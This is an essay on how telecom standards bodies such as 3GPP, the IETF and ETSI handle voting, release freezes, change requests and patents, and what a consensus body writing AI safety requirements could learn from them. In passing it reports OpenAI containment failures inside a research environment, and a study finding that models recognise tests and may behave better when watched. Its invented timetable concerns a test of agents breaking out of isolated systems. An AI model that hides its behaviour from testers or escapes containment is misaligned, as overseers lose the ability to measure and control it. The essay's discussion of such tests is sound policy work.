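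*its profit under the rival's standard + γ × the concession ≥ the value of continuing to argue.*

Here γ is the fraction of what a firm gives up in a concession that benefits the firm receiving it. In an invented example, settling now would earn the winner 9 and the loser 4, while carrying on would be worth 6 to each. Together they would earn 13 by settling and 12 by carrying on, so they ought to settle. If γ is 1, the winner can give up 2, which leaves it with 7 and the loser with 6. If γ is a half, the winner must give up 4 to provide the same benefit. It would then have only 5, less than the 6 it would get by carrying on, so they go on arguing.

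Some delay is useful in this model because a better proposal may come along. The delay is too long only if firms gain privately from winning *and* concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the losers.

To test this, Simcoe used 2,601 proposals that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of addresses on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". The IETF also publishes documents that it doesn't endorse as standards. They go through the same process, often in the same group, but there is much less to gain by fighting over them. Simcoe looked at how much more the standards slowed down than these other documents as the commercial share rose. A simple comparison of commercial and academic groups could have misled him, because companies may be drawn to harder problems.

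Each additional percentage point in companies' share added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. That share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which corresponds to a delay of roughly eight months. Standards took 774 days on average, while documents without endorsement took 595. The effect was larger in areas where the technology changed faster.

Simcoe discusses a weakness in this comparison. When a proposal meets fierce resistance, its backers may stop trying to make it a standard and continue it as an ordinary document, which would blur the difference between the two groups. He tried several corrections, including one that used the wording of each first draft to identify what its authors originally intended. The direction of the result is plausible in any case, and it should worry anyone who wants AI developers to write standards by consensus. Nearly all of these developers are companies,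 their technology changes quickly, and they release new flagship models within months, whereas the average IETF standard took more than two years.

Simcoe also describes an earlier model he built with Joseph Farrell, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give up first. A firm that knows its technology is better has more reason to wait, so delay can help a committee find the better proposal, and the two economists asked when this is worth the time lost. With a safety rule, the same process would probably select for the wrong thing, because a developer holds out longer if the rule would cost it more. How long it holds out reveals little about how much harm the rule would prevent, since most of the people at risk don't take part in the negotiations.

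If a standards committee can't agree on how to make products compatible, firms can still let the market decide, follow a leader, or build converters between rival systems (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011, *Four Paths to Compatibility*). But when a committee deadlocks over safety requirements, each developer keeps its own rules, which may be what the objectors wanted.

### How few developers could block a rule

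3GPP has hundreds of members, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so its 71% voting threshold would work quite differently among them.

| Members voting | Votes needed to pass | Objectors needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 20 | 15 | 6 |
| 100 | 71 | 30 |

With three developers, the rule in effect requires unanimity, because two votes in favour make only 67%. With six, the number that signed the White House accord, two objectors can block a proposal, because the other four also make only 67%. A working agreement could still pass over a single objection. If one of two objectors agreed to abstain, the four votes in favour would make 80% of the five cast, which would be enough to pass. It may be easier to persuade a developer to abstain than to vote in favour.

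Suppose the six developers are deciding how many weeks of outside testing a model needs before release. The most they would accept is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks, and each votes for any requirement up to its own limit. The 71% rule takes five votes, so the strictest requirement that can pass is two weeks, the limit of the second most reluctant developer, although the average limit is five. A simple majority could pass four weeks, and a unanimous vote could pass no requirement at all.

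Developers might vote for strict rules. In the game described earlier, both firms gain from a penalty that applies to both, so each should vote for one. They are more likely to disagree over the details. A developer whose own test becomes the common standard has nothing to change, while its rivals may have to rebuild theirs. A developer with good safeguards might support a needlessly expensive rule because others would find it harder to follow. A high voting threshold protects small developers from such rules. It also protects existing rules, since two of the six developers could block attempts to weaken them, but the same two could block an update when new models had made the old test too easy.

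It is also unclear whether a compromise would be any good. In 1998 the engineers could give each technology its own part of the spectrum, and both would still work. When companies disagree about a number, they tend to end up somewhere in the middle. 3GPP's list includes a case from 2014 in which a group averaged all the companies' proposed figures, then averaged the result with the second least stringent figure. This method ends an argument quickly, but it favours the lenient side, and a company can shift the result by exaggerating. If the number were the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, the average of the developers' preferences would have no particular connection with the danger.

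### Ways around a blocking minority

An AI standards body could reserve seats for people who don't work for developers, such as academics and government scientists. If six developers and six independent members had one vote each, a proposal would need nine of the twelve votes. The independents would have to win over three developers, and blocking would take four objectors instead of the two needed if only the six developers voted. With fourteen independent members, all six developers would have to vote together to block a rule, and with fifteen they couldn't block one on their own.

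But outvoting the developers only helps if they comply. Unlike a phone maker, a developer that loses a vote could leave the body, unless a law or its customers required it to stay. Independent members might also slow decisions. In Simcoe's data, proposals by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors had less to offer in a bargain. That would be a poor reason to exclude independent members, but it suggests that they need bargaining power as well as seats.

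A second possibility is to change what happens when nobody agrees. An outside body could draft a strict requirement that took effect on a fixed date unless 71% of the members voted it down. With six developers, any two could keep it in force. In Simcoe's model, this lowers the value of continuing to argue. In the example above, if carrying on were worth 4 to each firm instead of 6, the loser would accept the winner's proposal without a concession. Telecom companies already face a similar situation, because they can't sell a new system until they agree on it.

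3GPP comes close to such a default with national legal requirements, which its groups include as options without debate. For AI, someone would need the authority to write the default, probably a government, or developers who had agreed to it before they knew whom it would hurt. The default would also have to be reasonably good, because two members could keep a useless test in force as easily as a useful one, and a developer that happened to pass the useless test might want to keep it.

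The members could also adopt a modest standard for everyone and add stricter levels that each developer may choose to meet. Four of the six could then go further without waiting for the other two, and everyone would at least use the same definitions. Because the stricter levels are optional, this is the easiest change to agree on, but it also does the least about the developers who most need a rule. Companies may build only the part they can't avoid, as T-Mobil worried in 1998. The stricter levels would matter if governments or large customers asked for them by name, as some buyers do with security certificates.

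## How requirements are scheduled and updated: releases, freezes and change requests

Phone and chip makers implement 3GPP's specifications "almost in parallel with the writing of them", according to ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the European edition of 3GPP's manual for handling specifications. A late change can therefore ruin work that a manufacturer has already paid for. To limit this risk, 3GPP publishes its deadlines years ahead, stops adding functions when a deadline arrives, and handles later corrections through a formal procedure. An AI standards body would need some of this discipline, but AI developers release new flagship models every few months, and most of 3GPP's timetable is far slower.

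### One feature's route through a release

When a firefighter's phone can't reach a colleague's directly, phones in between can relay the call. Release 19 allowed one such relay, and Release 20 allows up to two more, as Lipford reported in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety* (2026). Lipford works for the First Responder Network Authority, which represents American emergency services in 3GPP.

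A new feature usually starts with a feasibility study, sometimes called stage 0. In stage 1, 3GPP describes the service as its users would see it. In stage 2, it works out the architecture, meaning what phones and each part of the network do and what information they exchange. In stage 3, it writes the protocols, down to the individual messages. It then writes the machine-readable files that define the exact layout of each message. The tests that check whether a product meets the specification form an unofficial stage 4.

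Each stage ends with a freeze, after which no new functions can be added. The dates below come from Jain and Chen (2026), in *3GPP Release 20*, and from Lipford.

| Freeze | Release 20 (5G part) | Release 21 (first 6G specifications) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, services | June 2025 | March 2027 |
| Stage 2, architecture | September 2026 | June 2028 |
| Stage 3, protocols | March 2027 | December 2028 |
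| Message layouts | June 2027 | March 2029 |

Both releases allow 24 months from the first freeze to the last, not counting the earlier studies. Three months before each architecture freeze, the groups check that at least 80% of the work is done.

The relay feature has kept up with this timetable. The architecture group had finished its part by December 2025. In June 2026, 3GPP approved further work on the protocols, while the security and radio groups continued their own work.

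Readers can follow a document's progress from its version number. A draft whose number starts with 1 is at least 60% stable by the group's own estimate, and one that starts with 2 is at least 80% stable. When the parent group approves the document, the first part of the number becomes the release number, such as 20. From then on, changing the technical content requires a change request.

### How a change request works

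Any Individual Member can submit a change request. On the form, the member identifies the exact version to change, gives the reason, and describes what would happen if the group refused. Each request should deal with a single topic, so that the group can accept or reject it whole. The member must also check whether the change would contradict any other specification and, if so, submit matching changes to that specification. The member must put the request in one of five categories, or it fails automatically.

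| Category | Purpose | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| A | Repeat a change already made to an earlier release | Allowed if the original change was |
| B | Add or remove a feature | Only to bring the release's specifications into line with each other |
| C | Change how a feature works | Same as B |
| D | Improve the wording | Not allowed |
| F | Correct an error | Only if the error is serious and common, or someone entered an earlier change wrongly |

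The parent group can make an exception and add a function to a frozen specification, but only by consensus.

3GPP's engineers call the standard for late corrections "frequent and serious misoperation". This works for phones because a fault that drops one call in a million can wait for the next release. It would be a poor standard for AI safety because even one failure in a million could be catastrophic if a filter lets through a request for help with a pathogen. An AI body would need to allow urgent corrections for errors that are either frequent or serious.

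The categories might transfer well to AI, because AI developers also change their products after launch. A standards body could require developers to classify each change to a model and run the tests set for its class. For example, a new filter might require only the misuse tests, while further training would require all the tests. A developer that didn't classify a change would also have to run them all.

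### Why several releases run at once

In June 2026, 3GPP was working on at least four releases. It was preparing conformance tests for Release 18, maintaining Release 19, writing protocols for Release 20 and collecting service requirements for Release 21. Release 19 had been open only to corrections since December 2025, as Critical Communications Review's *3GPP Freezes Release 19 Specifications and Advances 6G Standardisation Efforts* (2026) reported.

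Manufacturers can then build from a stable release while other engineers design the next one. Still, 3GPP expects a considerable number of corrections to a release for at least two years after its official end date, according to 3GPP's *Releases*. If an error appears in Release 18 and also affects Releases 19 and 20, whoever finds it prepares a separate change request for each, and the parent group decides on all three together. This prevents a fault that 3GPP has fixed in one release from returning in the next.

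New functions go only into the latest release that is still open. If 3GPP added one to a frozen release, two phones built to the same release could behave differently. 3GPP also has to keep changes from breaking older phones. Each phone sends the network a list of the features it supports, and the network uses only those. Message formats leave room for extra fields, which older phones ignore.

AI safety needs this kind of compatibility less, and the rule against adding functions to old releases could do harm. If researchers discover a new way to get dangerous help from models, it probably works on last year's models as well as the latest. A developer that still sells the old models should have to add a safeguard against it to them too.

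An AI body would need to keep results comparable when it replaces a test. Otherwise, no one could tell from a higher score on the new test whether models had become more dangerous. Running both tests on the same few models before retiring the old one would solve most of the problem.

### When a feature misses the freeze

3GPP's groups are supposed to keep to a freeze date as far as possible and move unfinished features to the next release. They may delay the freeze if so many features are late that the release would contain little new, and they can plan a very complex feature across two releases from the start.

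For example, one feature that Lipford follows, "discreet listening", would let authorised staff listen in on an incident when the officer involved can't safely operate a phone, as in a hostage situation. The feature turned out to be complicated, and its completion date is now June 2027, three months after the protocol freeze for Release 20. Without an exception, it would have to wait for Release 21, whose protocols are due at the end of 2028.

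In telecom, this rule puts pressure on the companies that want a feature. They lose sales while they wait, so they have a reason to finish on time, and nobody else has to wait for them. But the companies that would have to follow a safety requirement may be glad to see it delayed. A developer that opposed a new test could avoid it for another year and a half just by prolonging the argument until the freeze.

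3GPP has a good record of keeping to its dates. In June 2025, it was aiming for a functional freeze of Release 19 in September (3GPP, 2025), and it met that target. It also expected the last 6G freeze no earlier than March 2029, and a year later it settled on that month. *6G standards take shape while 5G investment continues* (Mercer, 2026) still gave the same dates in October.

But a fixed date doesn't settle disagreements. At the June 2026 plenaries, operators wanted to know how they would move their networks from 5G to 6G. The chair of the radio group said that "no decisions were possible" and hoped for proposals in September. Vodafone had warned that a September decision would work only if the group immediately made the choices that affect hardware. An analysis quoted by the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog points out that the package of 6G work due for approval in March 2027 is partly a placeholder,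 because three of the radio working groups will settle their content three months later.

### The early version of 5G

3GPP can also publish part of a release early. Several operators wanted to launch 5G sooner than planned, so in December 2017 the radio group approved an early version of Release 15 for 5G base stations that relied on an existing 4G core network. Many of the first commercial 5G networks used this version. The version that worked with a new 5G core followed in June 2018, and the functional freeze for the whole release came in March 2019. For 6G, 3GPP has decided against early versions and will deliver Release 21 all at once, according to Ngo and colleagues.

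An AI standards body could use the same method when only part of a requirement is ready. It might first require developers to report the results of their existing tests in a common format, which they could do within weeks, and add a common test later. As with 5G, the early part would have to be useful on its own, since the rest might take longer than expected.

### Comparing the clocks

3GPP's manual recommends roughly annual releases, but the gaps between functional freezes since Release 15 have ranged from about 15 months to two years. 5G will have taken six releases when Release 20 is complete, according to Qualcomm's *3GPP Release 20*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes standards for most industries, lets its committees choose an 18-, 24- or 36-month schedule for developing a standard. Committees can miss those targets, and the European standards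 meant to support the AI Act are also late.

Release 19 is a convenient period for a comparison with AI. Work on it began in the first quarter of 2024, according to ATIS (2024), and ended in December 2025. Anthropic's announcements from those two years include eight models that it presented as its best, or as an upgrade of its best:

| Date | Model |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
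| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 |

That is one every three months. Excluding the upgrades of October 2024 and August 2025, there are still six. The pace has continued since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and published the safety report for its successor, Fable 5.1, less than three months later.

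A requirement that took as long as Release 19 would have been about eight models late. However, 3GPP's main groups also approve change requests at meetings every three months. This quarterly cycle suits AI better than the release cycle does.

The speed of AI progress can also change during a release. In November 2026 OpenAI published perplexity figures for its models after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of these models against their release dates. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, it would fall as much during an 18-month release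 as in more than ten years at the older rate.

The newer rate is based on less than a year of models from one company. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the fast period may be brief. Either way, a committee that set its timetable in 2025 would have badly misjudged the rate in 2026.

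Bruno Zerbib, technology chief of the French telecom operator Orange, has also questioned the point of fixing a definition of 6G years ahead when developers retrain AI models every month, as Broadband Breakfast's *As 6G Approaches, European Commission Bets Millions on Continental Tech Leadership* reported. 3GPP's long freezes exist largely because companies have to build hardware. AI safeguards are mostly software, so their specifications can change more often. Developers would still need a test to stay fixed for the few weeks it takes to run, and a simple way to ensure this is to apply the version in force when testing began.

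### What would count as a generation of AI models

A telecom engineer can say whether a phone supports Release 17, but AI has no equivalent because each developer decides when to give a model a new name. For example, Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Axios, Fable 5 also passes certain risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so testing either model alone wouldn't show how the product behaves.

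Products also change after launch. Anthropic revised its safety report for Fable 5 after changing the safeguard against using the model to develop other frontier models. The report also notes some weaknesses in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide. Anthropic largely dealt with these by editing the standing instructions that its app gives the model, and planned to address them in training for later models. A customer who uses the model without those instructions might not get the improvement. So testers need to record the version of the model, its instructions and its filters with each result.

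A safety requirement that applies only at launch also comes too late for some purposes, because developers use models internally, including for research, before they release them. OpenAI's containment failures in 2026 happened inside its own research environment. The chart by Cotra and colleagues includes an internal OpenAI model, which they excluded when fitting their trend lines.

Perplexity might provide an outside definition of a generation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes using it to compare developers and "inform shared safety standards". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), describes how developers could adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published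 Anthropic's figures in response.

The measure has the advantage of being available before the later stages of a model's training. It may also be better than counting the computing power a developer used, since developers keep getting more out of the same computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment to this effect and considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

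Perplexity also misses a lot about a model's capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage developers to put more effort into that stage, which has its own safety problems.

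Comparing results between developers would also be difficult in practice. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own private collection, but two developers can compare results only if they use the same text. That text would have to be available to all developers and absent from their training data. An independent organisation could keep it and run the measurement for all of them.

### Dates or thresholds

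Developers' own safety frameworks already use capability thresholds instead of dates. A common standard could do the same and apply a requirement to any model above a certain capability level, whenever it is released. With a fixed date, a developer could avoid the requirement by releasing a dangerous model a week early, while a harmless model released a week after the date would have to meet it.

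But a threshold only determines when a requirement applies, and a committee still has to write the requirement by then. Suppose the committee sets a threshold 0.05 below the current best model on OpenAI's perplexity scale. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, it would have 27 months to finish the requirement. At the pace since February 2026, it would have less than four. Nobody can predict which pace will apply, so the committee should write requirements on a fixed schedule and use the threshold only to decide which models are covered.

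A threshold that brings expensive duties also gives developers a reason not to try very hard to find out what their models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both dealt with this by applying safeguards when they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. A common standard could make this compulsory by applying the requirement unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. The strength of that evidence would depend on the capability tests.

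Expiry dates could stop old tests from being kept out of habit, which matters because models learn to recognise tests. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better than usual, so a test that worked at one freeze might be useless by the next.

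It would be safer for test results to expire than for the requirement itself to expire. If the requirement lapsed unless members renewed it with 71% of the vote, two out of six developers could abolish it by refusing. If results expired instead, a developer whose pass was about to run out would have to retest the model with the latest version of the test, and would gain nothing from blocking a renewal.

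A body could also separate the parts of a requirement that should last from those that have to change. The main document would set out which models need testing, who tests them, when, and what the developer must record and report. An annex would contain the tasks, the test's computing budget and the pass mark. Members could revise the main document every year or two and the annex every quarter.

3GPP already keeps its test specifications in separate documents, which can come out long after the rest of a release. Lipford reports that during 2026 3GPP approved five pieces of work on conformance tests for emergency-service features in Release 18, which had its functional freeze in March 2024. Phone makers have other reasons to make their products work in the meantime, but if an AI safety requirement had to wait two years for its test, nobody could check compliance until then.

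However, the annex would contain most of what developers care about. A rule to test every model for dangerous cyberattack skills means little if the tasks are too hard for any model or the pass mark is generous. Members who lost the argument over the main document could try to reverse the outcome through the annex, where decisions are quicker and fewer outsiders are watching. The body could limit this by fixing the purpose of each test in the main document and having outside experts publish an opinion on every change that made a test easier to pass.

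### A timetable for one new test

Suppose six developers and some independent experts have set up a standards body with quarterly plenaries. They want a common test of whether an AI agent can break out of an isolated computer system. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | Four members propose the test, and the plenary approves a three-month study |
| 16 April 2027 | The study group reports on trials with current models, and the plenary approves the main document |
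| 16 July 2027 | The plenary freezes the first annex, with the tasks, computing budget and pass mark |
| 1 October 2027 | The test becomes compulsory for every new model above the threshold, before its developer first uses it as an agent |
| 22 October 2027 | A tester reports that one model recognises the test system as fake |
| 12 November 2027 | Members approve an urgent correction by email, and developers have 30 days to retest affected models |
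| 31 December 2027 | Deadline for testing models that were already in use on 1 October |
| 14 January 2028 | The plenary approves the second annex, with new tasks |
| 14 July 2028 | Results from the first annex expire |

The test takes effect eight and a half months after it is proposed. With the same three-month study but 3GPP's usual 24 months between the first freeze and the last, it would take effect in the spring of 2029. Most of the time saved comes from combining the stages, which is possible because nobody has to design a chip or make different companies' equipment work together. Even so, a developer that kept to Anthropic's pace would release two or three flagship models before October.

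Two further rules would help with this gap. If a model crossed the threshold before October, its developer would have to run the latest draft of the test, however rough, and publish the result. If the annex wasn't ready on 16 July, a strict default would apply from October, such as keeping every agent above the threshold off outside networks, whereas 3GPP would simply hold the annex over. Members would have to agree to this default in April, along with the main document.

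July is the date most likely to slip. Three months of study and three months of drafting are enough only if some members already have a test that works reasonably well. For a new kind of danger, the first year might produce only a list of failed attempts. The body would also need people to revise the annex every quarter. Far fewer people know how to test frontier models than know how to design mobile networks, and many of those testers already work for the developers and are busy testing the next model.

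## Patents, licensing and who pays for the work

Companies pay for nearly all the engineering in 3GPP's specifications, and many hope to recover the money through patents. A company that gets its patented invention into a specification can ask for a fee from everyone who builds a phone that follows it. This helps explain why companies submitted more than 100,000 technical contributions to 3GPP meetings in 2021 (IPWatchdog, 2021). A safety requirement normally earns its authors nothing, so an AI standards body would need some other way to pay for the work.

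### What a patent owner promises

A standard-essential patent covers technology that a product must use to comply with the standard, so every manufacturer must license it or infringe it. The patent policy in ETSI's directives (2022) defines essentiality on technical grounds alone. If engineers could avoid the patent with a design that costs ten times as much, the patent isn't essential.

3GPP has no patent policy of its own. Under Article 55 of its Working Procedures, Individual Members must follow the policy of the Organizational Partner they belong to. Members "should" declare potentially essential patents as early as possible, and the partners "should encourage" them to grant licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. ETSI, one of these partners, has firmer rules.

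| Situation | What follows under ETSI's policy |
|---|---|
| A member helps to write a standard | It makes reasonable efforts to tell ETSI about its essential patents in good time, but it doesn't have to search for them |
| A member proposes a technology | It points out, in good faith, any of its patents that might become essential if the group accepts the proposal |
| ETSI learns of an essential patent | The Director-General asks the owner for an irrevocable written promise, within three months, to license on FRAND terms |
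| The owner sells the patent | The promise passes to the buyer |
| The owner refuses before publication | ETSI looks for an alternative, and if there is none, work on the standard stops |
| The owner refuses after publication | Members vote on changing the standard to avoid the patent, and if no solution emerges, ETSI turns to the European Commission |

The owner may make its promise conditional on getting licences in return. ETSI doesn't define a fair price. It leaves licence terms to the companies and takes no position on how to interpret its own policy, according to ETSI's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)*. Under the policy, as reviewed in the papers of 3GPP (2004), engineers are supposed to choose the best technical solution even if someone has patented it, and companies negotiate the details of the licences before they launch a product. So engineers choose a technology before anyone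 knows what the licences will cost.

### Nobody checks the declarations

Patent owners decide which patents to declare. *Truly Standard-Essential Patents?* (Brachtendorf, Gaessler and Harhoff, 2020) notes that standards bodies typically neither verify nor challenge these declarations, probably because of the cost and legal risk. According to IPWatchdog, owners had declared more than 72,000 patent families by 2021, five times as many as ten years earlier. A family is a group of patents on the same invention, usually in different countries.

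A basic check takes one to three days and costs €600 to €1,800 per patent. Patent pools, which license many owners' patents together, pay roughly €5,000 to €15,000 for a more careful check, and one fit for a lawsuit costs at least €20,000. Checking one patent from each of the 72,000 families would cost €43 million to €130 million with basic checks, and up to about €1.1 billion with the kind pools use. The industry could afford the basic checks, but an owner that disliked the result would probably still go to court.

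Many declarations would fail such a check. In 2005 Goodman and Myers had experts examine the patents that companies had declared for 3G, and found about a fifth of the patent families essential. Brachtendorf and his colleagues used software to compare the wording of patents with that of the 2G, 3G and 4G specifications, after calibrating it with engineers' assessments from an American lawsuit between TCL and Ericsson. The share of declared patents that were probably essential fell with each generation. It was also about twice as high for the company with the highest share as for the one with the lowest, so counting declarations can badly misrepresent each company's contribution.

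Patent owners have a reasonable defence for declaring patents that prove not to be essential. Companies often declare patents before the standard is final, and both the standard and the patent claims may change afterwards. JD Supra's *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs* points out that ETSI's forms cover patents that might be essential, and that the promise to license applies only to those that turn out to be. Because a company risks breaking ETSI's rules if it declares too few patents but usually risks nothing if it declares too many, even honest companies would submit long lists.

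### Trading patents in GSM

Companies that own essential patents often exchange licences to reduce the fees they owe each other. Suppose Firm A would owe Firm B $30 million a year for B's patents, and B would owe A $25 million for A's. If they exchange licences, A pays only the difference of $5 million. A newcomer of the same size with no patents would owe the two firms perhaps $55 million.

Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000), in *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure*, built a database of GSM's essential patents from patent statistics and from what manufacturers had told ETSI. GSM's designers had tried to prevent any single owner from blocking the standard, but it still came to include many essential patents.

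Motorola had the strongest position. It generally preferred exchanging licences to selling them, so it mostly dealt with companies whose patents it wanted, such as Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel. According to Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2002), Motorola could largely determine who entered the new market. Although the standard was public, not every company could get the licences needed to use it. ETSI adopted its FRAND rules only after GSM was in service.

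### Ericsson and Qualcomm block each other

The FRAND rules didn't prevent a worse dispute over 3G. In August 1998, about six months after ETSI's vote on 3G, Qualcomm (1998) announced that it was "not prepared to grant irrevocable licenses" for W-CDMA on ETSI's terms. RCR Wireless' *ITU Members Say OK to 3G Technical Work* reported that Qualcomm wanted a single 3G standard that would also work with the core networks common in America. Ericsson claimed patents on cdma2000, the rival system Qualcomm supported, and would license them only if each region could choose its own technology and other companies fully reciprocated.

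Under the ITU's rules, a patent owner that refuses to license can prevent the ITU from recommending a technology. The ITU received 16 candidate technologies for 3G, ten of them for networks on the ground, and gave patent owners until 31 December 1998 to promise licences. When the deadline passed, two member companies were still blocking each other's proposals. The ITU (1999) admitted that it couldn't verify their claims, and its radio director asked an advisory group whether a competitor's unproven claim should be enough to stop a standard. Most of the experts who met in Kuala Lumpur in February wanted to keep to the agreed schedule. The ITU planned to mark the disputed parts of the standard in footnotes and remove those parts later if the companies hadn't settled.

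Qualcomm and Ericsson settled their lawsuits in March 1999 (Qualcomm, 1999). They licensed each other's patents, with royalties on phones, and promised to license them to the rest of the industry on fair terms. Ericsson also bought Qualcomm's network equipment business, including its research staff. Both companies agreed to support "a single world CDMA standard" with three optional modes, each compatible with both the European and the American type of core network.

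The deal removed the obstacle to 3G, and the ITU published its first specifications 14 months later. Both companies had a strong reason to settle, because neither could be sure of selling 3G equipment while the other could block it. But two of the three modes were the rival systems under a common name, and operators went on building separate networks. The Los Angeles Times (1999) was therefore too hopeful in telling readers that in several years they would be able to use the same phone in different countries.

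### Patents filed in time for the meeting

A former head of a large company's research laboratory said that he sent staff to standards meetings to listen. Afterwards they met in the hotel room, combined other companies' ideas and immediately prepared patent applications. *Patents in Standards and Innovation* (Kang, 2014) repeats this story and tests how common such behaviour is. Kang later published a version of the study with Rudi Bekkers.

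Kang examined 77 meetings of the 3GPP group that specifies the radio signal, from 1999 to 2010. For each week, he counted the patents that companies filed and later declared essential.

| When the company filed | All such patents per week | Patents per week by inventors who attended |
|---|---|---|
| Week before a meeting | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| During a meeting | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Other times | 2.6 | 1.3 |

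Some of this is innocent. A company has to apply for a patent before it shows an invention to others, so a meeting works as a deadline, much as a conference does for academics. Companies that did not attend a meeting filed few extra patents in the week before it but twice as many as usual during it, possibly because 3GPP puts the proposals online.

Kang therefore also measured quality by how often later patents cited each one. Among essential patents by inventors who attended, those filed in the week before a meeting had clearly fewer citations than those from quieter periods. But attendees were good at getting them into the standard. Among 14,524 patents by people who went to these meetings, the odds that the owner later declared a patent essential were about 70% higher if it was filed in the week before a meeting.

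Citations are a rough measure of merit, and Kang had to rely on the owners' own declarations. But an earlier study by Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011) had similar results. They found that valuable patents were more likely to become essential, though the owner's participation in the standards work was a much better predictor. Royalties evidently attract contributions to a standard, including some made mainly to earn royalties.

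### Hold-up, hold-out and the price of a licence

Phone makers complain most about hold-up, in which a patent owner charges more once switching to another technology has become expensive. If an alternative would cost only 10 cents more per phone before a group chooses a technology, the patent owner can't ask for much more than 10 cents. Once manufacturers have built factories around the chosen technology, switching might cost $5 per phone, and the owner can ask for almost that much, even though its invention is no better than before. The owner can also threaten to have a court ban sales. A Dutch court refused Samsung such a ban against Apple, partly because Samsung had sued before it answered Apple's request for terms. Samsung then made a single offer, 2.4% of the full price of the products.

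Patent owners complain about hold-out, in which a manufacturer uses the invention first and argues about payment later. The manufacturer can do this because the specification is public, and it gains by waiting if the worst a court will do is order it to pay the normal royalty. Hoppe-Jänisch describes a dispute over 4G in Düsseldorf in which the owner asked for a fee and the manufacturer wanted to exchange licences instead of paying. They had not exchanged specific offers. The European Court of Justice used this case in 2015 to set out steps for both sides. An owner must make a written offer before it seeks a ban, and a manufacturer must answer promptly and provide security for payment.

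Estimates of the total cost of smartphone patent royalties vary widely. In 2014 an Intel lawyer and two outside lawyers added up the royalties patent owners demanded and got more than $120 for a $400 phone. Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki later added up what patent owners had actually earned and found a little over 3% of the value of phones sold, or about $13 on a $400 phone. Few companies pay the advertised rates, so the $120 figure overstates what they pay. The later estimate somewhat understates the total burden because it leaves out the value of licences that companies exchange.

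I doubt the second figure is a sign that patent owners dominate the industry, though an average can hide much worse terms for small manufacturers.

 

In *The economic case against licensing negotiation groups in the Internet of Things*, Barnett (2022) sides with patent owners. He doubts that their royalties are excessive and opposes letting manufacturers bargain as a group.

*Standards and the European patent system*, a study by the European Patent Office, reports that most companies agree on licences without going to court. The new Unified Patent Court still received 23 disputes over standard-essential patents in its first 19 months. When judges set the price, they can disagree as widely as the companies. In 2023 an English judge decided that Apple owed about $56 million for a worldwide licence to the mobile patents of Optis, a licensing company. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal, applying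 the same promise to license on fair and reasonable terms, raised this to $502 million, and Apple said it would appeal.

The European Commission proposed a partial remedy in 2023, with official checks on samples of declared patents and non-binding opinions on total royalties. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. After three decades, the industry still has no accepted way to work out a FRAND price. An AI body that promised contributors "reasonable" payment would probably face the same dispute.

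### Who would pay for a safety requirement

Phone makers can pay royalties out of sales that the standard makes possible. A safety requirement mostly adds costs, and a royalty would add more. In the game described earlier, a developer gains 1 by skipping the safety measures. If complying also meant paying 0.5 to an outside patent owner, the developer would gain 1.5 by skipping them. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 6 instead of 4 to deter skipping.

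The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, offers a better precedent. Companies that join one of its working groups agree to license their essential patents for free. They can exclude a patent, but only if they say so within a fixed period after an early draft appears, which gives the group time to design around it. Companies accept this because they earn money from what they build on the web. AI developers similarly earn money by selling access to models, not safety tests. But the W3C's policy binds only those who take part, so an outsider with a patent on a common safeguard could still demand payment.

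Even if licences are free, someone has to pay the people who write the tests. Suppose a standards body employs 50 people to do this, at $500,000 a year each including computing, for a total of $25 million a year. Suppose too that common tests save each of six developers $10 million a year in duplicated work. No developer would pay the full $25 million to save $10 million, but any three could split the cost at about $8.3 million each and still save money. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for three others to pay.

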